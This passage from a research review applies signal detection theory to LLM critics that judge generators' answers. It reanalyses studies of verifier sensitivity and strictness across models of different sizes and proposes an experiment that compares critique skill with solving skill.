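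In one problem, two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the chance that their sum is even is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but added up all of them, including the odd sums, and concluded that the chance was 100%. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B, caught the error and gave the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people choose 2 but otherwise reasoned correctly, and the same critic accepted its answer of 25/36. Zhou and colleagues note that the critic had already shown it could solve the problem. But Llama's answer included the case that GPT-4o left out, so the critic only had to remove a wrong term from the sum and may never have found the missing case on its own.

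### How much of the fall is a change in criterion?

Zhou and colleagues' critics accepted more right answers as generators got stronger, so their false alarms fell. Qwen2.5-72B's drop in hits therefore does not by itself show that its sensitivity collapsed. The table illustrates this by combining the two measured hit rates with invented false-alarm rates.

| Answers judged by Qwen2.5-72B | Hit rate | False-alarm rate (illustrative) | d′ | c |
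|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B's | 0.68 | 0.10 | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B's, if false alarms stay the same | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-32B's, if false alarms also fall | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 1.42 |

If the critic's false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, the critic would have lost most of its sensitivity (d′). If the rate fell to 3%, it would have kept about half its sensitivity, and part of the drop in hits would come from the critic flagging answers less readily. The rate would have to fall to about 0.3% for d′ to stay at 1.75.

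Other features of the comparison may exaggerate the loss. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ in family as well as strength, and a Qwen critic may share more mistakes with a Qwen generator than with a Llama one. Errors in the answer key may also exaggerate it. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues counted hits only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. A problem whose official answer is wrong always passes that filter. A strong generator will often give the correct answer, the critic will accept it, and the evaluator will record a miss.

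In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) separated criterion from sensitivity more directly. The study used 19 reward models, critics that give each answer a score instead of a verdict, to score answers to 500 maths problems from two Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. Iyengar then set a separate pass mark for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed. This holds false alarms at 10%, so any remaining difference in hits reflects sensitivity. With these pass marks, 9 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce.

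So the larger model's answers had received higher scores whether they were right or wrong. This is good evidence that some of the fall along a generator curve can be a change of criterion, which users can correct if they have labelled answers from the new generator. It is weaker evidence that sensitivity does not fall, because the test involved one pair of generators from one family and counted reward models without regard to the size of each difference. Nine out of 19 is also compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 70%.

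Iyengar's results for code show a real loss of sensitivity. The critic was a fixed set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the output. A larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 generators, this share had an almost perfect positive correlation with how often the generator was right. A correct program should pass the original tests whichever model wrote it, so false alarms did not fall to offset the missed errors. The tests also have no pass mark to adjust.

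Explanations don't seem to make stronger models' errors easier to catch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well raters, mostly language models, could use an answer's explanation to judge whether the answer was right. The seven generators became more accurate with larger size and further training, but the raters judged their answers no better, and sometimes worse, particularly when the answers were wrong. This could mean that the raters were less able to tell stronger models' right answers from wrong ones (lower sensitivity), or that they were more willing to accept any answer as right (a more lenient criterion).

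Errors in newer models' work can be subtle. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts marked university-level proofs by models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They gave many proofs about 0.75 out of 1, a score for proofs with a sound structure but a few fatal gaps. These marks show the kind of errors critics now face, but they don't measure how many of those errors critics catch.

### Better critics on the same answers

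The critic curve generally rises, but size is only one reason. Naik and colleagues' comparison of small and frontier critics on olympiad proofs fits this curve because every critic read the same proofs. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) also used fixed proofs, written in a formal language that a computer can check. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 70.1% of them correctly. A 7-billion-parameter critic trained on comparisons of good and bad answers judged 52.8% correctly, more than several models ten times its size. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which is trained to write such proofs, judged 13.7% correctly.

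This may be weaker evidence than it looks that a model can learn to produce answers without learning to judge them. When the same prover had to choose between two proofs, it scored 9.4%, far below guessing. A model that merely couldn't tell good proofs from bad would score close to chance, so the prover's specialised training may have left it unable to follow the instructions for judging.

In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model as a critic on about 160,000 programs from earlier training runs, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the result of running the program. Throughout training, the critic accepted about 96% of correct programs, while the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%.

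Those figures and the final accuracy of about 89% imply that roughly 70% of the programs were right. If that share applied throughout, the hit rate rose from about 0.39 to 0.73 while the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.04. The critic's d′ would then have risen from about 1.5 to 2.4, which means it got better at telling wrong programs from right ones and didn't just become stricter.

A critic's training data can matter more than its size. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), training critics on geometry problems raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points for both 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. The larger critics scored only about 4 points higher than the smaller ones, and that difference is uncertain because the larger size had only two training runs.

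Developers can also improve a critic by combining several. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used up to 33 critics to choose among one generator's answers. They define the generation-verification gap as the share of questions for which the generator gave at least one right answer, minus the share for which the critics chose a right one. Given enough labelled examples, weighting the critics by reliability raised the success rate by up to 11.2 points over a simple average. Their method, Weaver, estimates the weights from how the critics agree and disagree, so it needs very few labels. The gap also depends on how many answers the generator gives, since more answers make it more likely that at least one is right.

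Extra reasoning time has mixed effects. Naik and colleagues found that every critic gave more consistent verdicts when it reasoned for longer. Zhou and colleagues found that two Qwen3 critics that reason at length caught a larger share of errors as problems got easier, unlike ordinary critics. These two critics still caught a smaller share of errors when the answers came from stronger generators.

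*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared ten-token verdicts with verdicts given after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word). Of the 13 small critics that could do both, eight were more accurate on maths when they answered quickly, and eight were more accurate on general questions when they reasoned first. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on a test of what pronouns refer to. But all these critics were shown the correct answer, and on maths problems they often only had to match two numbers, which leaves little for reasoning to add. The results therefore don't show how much reasoning helps a critic that can't see the correct answer.

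### When both improve together

Testing models on their own answers shows what happens when critics and generators both improve, because the two improve at the same rate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks. Models that solved more problems were more accurate critics overall, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models from the same family. They accepted a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families. Larger models also rejected correct answers less often.

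When models checked their own answers, hits and false alarms both tended to fall as the models improved, which suggests a more lenient criterion. Sensitivity could have risen or fallen, and accuracy doesn't show which, because a lenient critic's accuracy rises with the generator's success rate even if the critic gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Lu and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, mainly measure how much filtering improves accuracy. Gains were smallest when models checked their own work, and more accurate models gained no more than others, but they also had less room to gain. The same problem affects the finding by Lu and colleagues that checking across families gives the largest gains, because a strong model's own answers leave less to correct than answers from the weaker generators in other families. The advantage of a critic from another family may therefore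 be smaller than it appears.

The gains may also be small because recent models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining errors were missed in one check by the same model, so a second check should find fewer of them even if the critic is just as sensitive.

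When models check their own answers, the joint curve also reflects any particular difficulty they have detecting their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the critic had written it. Using a different model as the critic would avoid this effect, but the joint curve could still fall if strong models increasingly make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of frontier critics from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, compared with 0.07 between a frontier critic and an open one.

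Recent frontier models don't always share so many errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on judging whether AI agents' work met the items on a rubric. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. They also differed in strictness, and GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. The paper compares critics of one generation on a fixed set of work, so its results can supply points on a critic curve but can't show whether critics are keeping pace with generators.

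Training a model as a critic can also make it a better generator. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model only to judge programs, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from about 20% to 26%. The next critic would therefore have different errors to detect.

A later model learned to write, judge and revise programs in a single training process. With the largest reasoning budget, it solved 61% of a set of hard competition problems, compared with 60% for a model that had learned to judge and write in separate stages. These scores measure the whole system, so they don't show whether the critic's d′ rose or fell as the programs improved.

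A smaller test of the jointly trained model does show that its critic limited its performance. The model wrote eight programs for each problem and used its own verdicts to choose one. It chose a correct program for 43% of problems with one verdict per program, and for 48% with eight. A perfect critic would have reached 54%. Extra verdicts don't help when the critic consistently judges a wrong program to be correct.

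## An experiment to compare critique with generation skill

Finding out whether critics gain sensitivity as fast as generators gain skill would require measuring both abilities on the same questions, in comparable units, across models of several sizes. Other researchers have tried many parts of the design proposed below, but the combination is untested.

M-ratio fails on free-text answers, but it works for a critic's verdicts on them, because the critic can only accept or reject each answer. The verdicts therefore have a d′ and a criterion, and the critic's confidence in them has a meta-d′.

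### The closest existing data

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer up to 8,000 multiple-choice questions and judge each other's answers. For each answer, the critic gave a verdict and a probability that the answer was right, which produced 413,562 usable judgements. Choi and colleagues were studying when an AI critic saves human labelling, so they didn't compute d′, but it can be calculated from the rates they report. On a second test, with 1,000 questions about images, GPT-5.5 rejected 60% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 0.38.

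Accuracy would have been misleading here. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers on the first test, but a critic that accepted every answer would have scored 81%.

These judgements would make a good pilot, because the models' own answers show how many of the same questions each can solve. But no model judged its own answers, nobody varied the critics' strictness, and the critics saw the answer options, which can contain clues. The experimenter would also have to convert the stated probabilities into confidence in the verdict, and report how often a critic rejects an answer it rates as probably right.

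### Questions and answers

The experiment needs about 500 questions with short, free-text answers that two people have checked independently. The questions should be hard enough for every critic to make mistakes. Barrett and colleagues found that meta-d′ can become unstable when hit or false-alarm rates are extreme, and one of their remedies was excluding data with any rate below 5% or above 95%. Current frontier models would fall outside those limits on many popular benchmarks, so the experimenters should run a pilot to find questions that the smallest model sometimes solves and the largest sometimes fails.

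Cai and colleagues screened their questions by removing those that GPT-5.4 failed or flagged as ambiguous or mislabelled. This takes little human effort, but it also removes sound questions that are too hard for GPT-5.4. Those questions are the most likely to separate strong critics, and human checking avoids removing them.

Several generators, including every model that will act as a critic, answer each question many times. The experimenter then draws two right and two wrong answers per question, for a total of 1,000 of each, and adds some of each critic's own right and wrong answers. Drawing equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question keeps differences in difficulty between questions from inflating d′.

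Natural errors are hard to collect for easy questions, so Cai and colleagues had a model write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. They kept these answers separate from the natural errors. Deliberate errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so they shouldn't count towards the main result.

To hide authorship, the experimenter puts every answer in the user's message in a fresh conversation, without naming its author. A text's position in the conversation can matter more than its stated author. Mazaheri and Mazaheri moved an earlier round of checking and repair between the model's own turn and the user's, and changed its stated author. False-alarm rates varied by 5.7 percentage points for Ministral but by less than one point for the two Qwen models. A critic might also recognise its own style, so another model could rewrite all the answers in a uniform format.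 At the end, the critics could try to guess which answers were theirs, and authorship was successfully hidden if they do no better than chance.

Each answer should appear in two versions, one with only the final result and one with the full working. A critic has little to check in a bare result, so that version favours the view that a critic must solve the problem itself. The full working lets the critic check the steps, which makes it the most favourable condition for the opposing view. Even the short version has to include the content of the answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues warn against showing a critic only the letter of a multiple-choice option. In an early version of their test that did this, the critic appeared to have no sensitivity because it had nothing to judge.

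### Verdicts, confidence and strictness

The critic first accepts or rejects the answer and then rates its confidence in that verdict from 1 to 4. These steps are separate because on a single scale from "definitely wrong" to "definitely right", one choice would supply both the verdict and the confidence, much like the log-probabilities that pushed M-ratio towards 1 on trivia questions. A single scale would be simpler, though, and Cai and colleagues used one with four labels. They listed the labels in random order so that a preference for the first option wouldn't be mistaken for a response bias, which is worth copying. Servajean and Servajean suggest collecting the verdict and the rating in two successive prompts, which would be worth trying on part of the set.

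The experimenter repeats the task under five instructions that weigh missed errors and false alarms differently, from "a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm" to the reverse. Each instruction gives one point on an ROC curve. Confidence ratings also give a curve, but Cacioli notes that Maniscalco and Lau call this "pseudo type-1", because nobody has moved the critic's threshold. If the two curves coincide, the instructions changed only how strict the critic was; otherwise, they may have changed how carefully it read the answers.

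Some models hardly respond to such instructions. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave one of their Qwen models their strongest instruction to be lenient, its false-alarm rate fell by only 1.8 points, a change they couldn't distinguish from zero. For a critic like that, the curve has to come from the confidence ratings.

The curve allows a test of whether right and wrong answers have equally wide distributions of suspicion. The test plots z(H) against z(F) and fits a straight line with intercept a and slope b. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, the slope is the ratio of the two widths (here, right answers over wrong ones), and

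AUROC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

In the earlier example of unequal widths, d′ was 2 or 1 depending on the threshold. The line through the two plotted points has a slope and intercept that are both about 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.81 that doesn't depend on the threshold. If a critic's slope is far from 1, AUROC calculated this way should replace d′ in comparisons.

### Measuring how well the critic solves

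In a separate run, the critic attempts each question 16 times without seeing any answer, under the same reasoning limit as when it critiques. Attempts that reach this limit before finishing count as failures, because leaving them out would inflate the solving rate.

These attempts yield two numbers for each question. The solving rate is s, and ρ is the share of attempts that end in the same wrong answer that the critic later has to judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues treat ρ as unknown, so a critic's shortfall from their formula can always be attributed to shared mistakes. If ρ were measured directly, that explanation would no longer always be available.

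The 16 attempts can also simulate a critic that only solves the question and compares answers. The simulated critic's suspicion score for an answer is the share of attempts that disagree with it. If 11 attempts give 408 and three give 418, the score is 5/16 for 408 and 13/16 for 418. Because these scores are graded, they are a fair baseline for a real critic's graded scores, unlike a formula for right-or-wrong verdicts. The baseline may still be slightly too weak, because seeing a candidate answer can help a critic solve the question.

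With 500 questions, each critic would produce 10,000 verdicts on bare answers, 2,000 on answers with working and 8,000 attempts at solving, plus 2,000 choices between paired answers. Eight critics would need less than half as many replies as Choi and colleagues collected, not counting the verdicts on the critics' own answers. The results belong side by side:

| Measure | Comes from | Shows |
|---|---|---|
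| Solving rate | Separate attempts | Generation skill |
| d′ | Verdicts | Sensitivity |
| c | Verdicts | Strictness |
| Within-question AUROC | Suspicion scores for answers to the same question | Sensitivity at any threshold, without the effect of difficulty |
| Reliability part of the Brier score | Confidence in verdicts | Calibration |
| M-ratio | Verdicts and confidence | How much of the evidence reaches the confidence rating |

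Calibration depends on the share of wrong answers, so the instructions should tell every critic that half of them are wrong.

### Putting solving and judging in the same units

A solving rate is a percentage and d′ is a number of standard deviations, so a critic that solves 70% of the questions with a d′ of 2 isn't obviously better at either task. One remedy is to divide the critic's AUROC by what its solving rate predicts, after subtracting the ½ that guessing would give:

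share achieved = (AUROC − ½) / (predicted AUROC − ½)

If the critic gives only a verdict, the answers are free text, and there are no shared mistakes, this simplifies to (H − F)/s. Cai and colleagues measured H, F and s on 180 questions about images, so we can calculate the share for their critics. The figures below are for answers without explanations and treat every question as free text, though some were not.

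| Critic | Solving rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 40.6% | 6.1% | 1.31 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 61.5% | 9.5% | 1.60 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 35.4% | 9.5% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 17.7% | 7.1% | 0.54 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 49.4% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 0.16 | −0.35 | 0.12 |

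Across all 14 critics, the rank correlation between solving rate and d′ is 0.74, so better solvers were generally better critics. But Gemini 3 Flash solved more questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro and achieved a much smaller share. Leniency explains part of that difference. With both thresholds at the midpoint, the shares would be 0.66 for Flash and 0.89 for Pro. GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote all the answers, had the lowest hit rate of the 14. Because there were only 96 wrong and 84 right answers, each d′ in the table is uncertain by 0.4 to 0.5 either way, so none of these comparisons between neighbouring critics is reliable.

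The share relies on the formula's assumptions that each question has one right answer and that the critic solves questions independently. It is unstable when the solving rate is near chance, because the denominator is close to zero. It can also fall while the critic's AUROC stays the same. Suppose a critic uses a quick check, such as the digit test, that gives it an AUROC of 0.75 regardless of how many questions it can solve. Its share is 2.5 if it solves 20% of the questions and 0.56 if it solves 90%. A plot of the share against model size should therefore include the AUROC.

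The other remedy is a forced choice. The critic sees one right and one wrong answer to the same question and picks the right one. If P is the proportion of correct choices,

d′ = √2 · z(P)

A critic that picks correctly 92% of the time has a d′ of 1.99. The same pairs can measure solving. The experimenter takes one of the critic's separate attempts, chooses whichever answer it matches, and tosses a coin if it matches neither. This solver is right with probability

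P = ½(1 + s − ρ)

Suppose a model solves 70% of the questions and repeats the wrong answer in 10% of attempts. Choosing the option that matches its own answer, and tossing a coin when neither does, would make it correct 80% of the time, for a d′ of 1.19. If the same model chooses correctly 85% of the time when it sees both answers, its d′ is 1.47, and its advantage from checking is 0.28. Matching answers and tossing coins doesn't produce the bell curves that d′ assumes, so for the solver d′ is only a change of scale, but it puts both abilities in the same unit.

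The forced choice assumes that the critic weighs the two answers separately and doesn't favour the first or the second. Showing each pair in both orders reveals any preference for one position, though averaging the two results doesn't fully correct for it. Servajean and Servajean mention another advantage of forced choice, which is that the equal-variance assumption is easier to defend when people choose between two stimuli. A possible weakness is that the critic can see where the two solutions disagree, which points it to the error. If P is clearly higher than the AUROC from single verdicts, the comparison itself probably helped.

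### How many answers it takes

The standard error of d′ follows from the two rates and the numbers of wrong and right answers, n_w and n_r:

SE² = H(1 − H) / (n_w φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n_r φ(z(F))²)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. With 200 wrong and 200 right answers, a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, the standard error is 0.15, so d′ is 1.99 ± 0.30 at 95% confidence. With 1,000 of each, d′ is 1.99 ± 0.13.

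Showing that two critics are equally sensitive takes far more data. Servajean and Servajean treat a difference in d′ as negligible only if its whole 95% interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. To meet that standard, two critics like this one would each need to judge about 3,500 wrong and 3,500 right answers. Fewer would be enough if both critics judged the same answers and tended to make the same mistakes.

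These figures assume that every verdict is independent, but answers to the same question share its difficulties. If each question has four wrong answers and the critic's verdicts on them correlate at 0.2, then 200 wrong answers provide as much information about the hit rate as 125 independent ones. Adding questions is therefore better than adding answers per question. To get accurate confidence intervals, the experimenter should resample whole questions, as Chen, Wei and colleagues did. Mazaheri and Mazaheri took eight verdicts per answer, which reveals small shifts in how readily a model rejects it. Repeated verdicts like these should also be kept together when resampling, because they are not independent.

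M-ratio needs more data than d′ because it depends on the critic's confidence ratings on its mistakes. In 400 verdicts, the critic above makes 64 mistakes, 32 of each kind, spread over four levels of confidence. A critic that errs 2% of the time makes only eight. Barrett and colleagues simulated people who completed 50 trials each and found that the estimates of meta-d′ were biased and more variable than those of d′. In an example with 300 trials, the bias was close to zero. Servajean and Servajean chose 20,000 sentences for their easiest task after trying the method on simulated data.

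A hierarchical fit can steady the M-ratios by pulling unusual values towards the average, but it could hide a real trend with model size if it treats all critics as one group. It is safer to pool one critic's results across several subjects, or to include model size in the fit. The fit should also estimate d′ and meta-d′ together, as Servajean and Servajean's fit did, so that uncertainty in both carries over to the ratio.

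If some rates are still 0 or 1, the usual correction of adding half an observation to each cell should be applied to every critic's counts, not just to those with extreme rates. Barrett and colleagues point out that this correction amounts to a mild prior belief that the rates lie between about 5% and 95%. That belief is wrong for a very strong critic, which is another reason to use harder questions.

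### What wrong labels do

Errors in the answer key do more damage than small samples, because extra data doesn't remove them. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the critic with rates of 0.84 and 0.16 appears to have a hit rate of

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772

and a false-alarm rate of 0.228. Its d′ of 1.99 then appears as 1.49. The loss grows with the critic's true sensitivity:

| True d′ | d′ with 10% of labels flipped |
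|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 1.99 | 1.49 |
| 4.11 | 2.39 |
| Perfect critic | 2.56 |

Bad labels would thus make sensitivity seem to level off in larger models even if it were still rising fast. With 1% of labels flipped, 1.99 appears as 1.93, which is tolerable. If an audit shows that a share e of the labels is wrong, the experimenter can recover the true hit rate from the observed rates H* and F*:

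H = [(1 − e)H* − eF*] / (1 − 2e)

The false-alarm rate has the same formula with H* and F* swapped. The formulas hold only if label errors are random, so they fail if a grader rejects correct answers from one generator more often than from another, as happened with the trivia grader that overturned a ranking of four models.

### What each view predicts

If a critic can judge only what it can solve, then at every model size its forced choices on bare answers should match those of a solver that compares its own answer with those shown and guesses at random when none matches. The table gives the predicted d′ if the critic never produces the displayed wrong answer itself, and if it does so in half of its failed attempts.

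| Solving rate | No shared mistakes | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 | −0.09 |
| 60% | 1.19 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 2.33 | 2.04 |

A critic would count against this view if it clearly beat the solver's d′ at several sizes, or if it could tell right answers from wrong ones on questions it can't solve. Some questions that seem unsolvable will be solvable, because a model that solves a question 17% of the time will still fail all 16 attempts about 5% of the time. The experimenter should therefore use one set of attempts to pick out the failed questions and a fresh set to measure the solving rate on them.

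If checking is easier than answering, critics should beat the solver, especially when they see the full working. This view is harder to refute because it leaves open how large the advantage should be and whether it should grow with model size. But an advantage close to zero for full solutions at every model size, with intervals narrow enough to exclude a useful gain, would be strong evidence against this view for that kind of question. An advantage that appeared only with full working would be harder to interpret, because the working can teach the critic a method as well as expose an error. A critic that had only learned the method should also solve similar new questions better after reading the working.

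Critics could beat the solver at every model size and still fail to keep pace with generators. The joint curve tests whether they keep pace, because it should stay level or rise with model size if they do and fall if they don't. The comparison has to use questions for which every generator produced both right and wrong answers. Otherwise the stronger generators' errors will come from harder questions, which alone could make the curve fall.

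The critics' verdicts on their own answers can show whether shared mistakes fully explain any trouble they have judging those answers. A model is likely to repeat an error it has already made, so ρ is higher for its own wrong answers and the predicted d′ is lower. If a critic meets the predicted d′ for other models' answers but falls below even the lower prediction for its own, it has some further difficulty judging its own work. If only c differs, the critic is just more lenient towards its own answers.

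Studies of people suggest a prediction for confidence: as model size increases, M-ratio stays level while AUROC2 rises. A steady rise in M-ratio would count against this prediction. A small fall would be little evidence against it, because the statistical bias that Guggenmos found could alone lower M-ratio by about 0.16 as a critic's d′ rose from 1 to 3.
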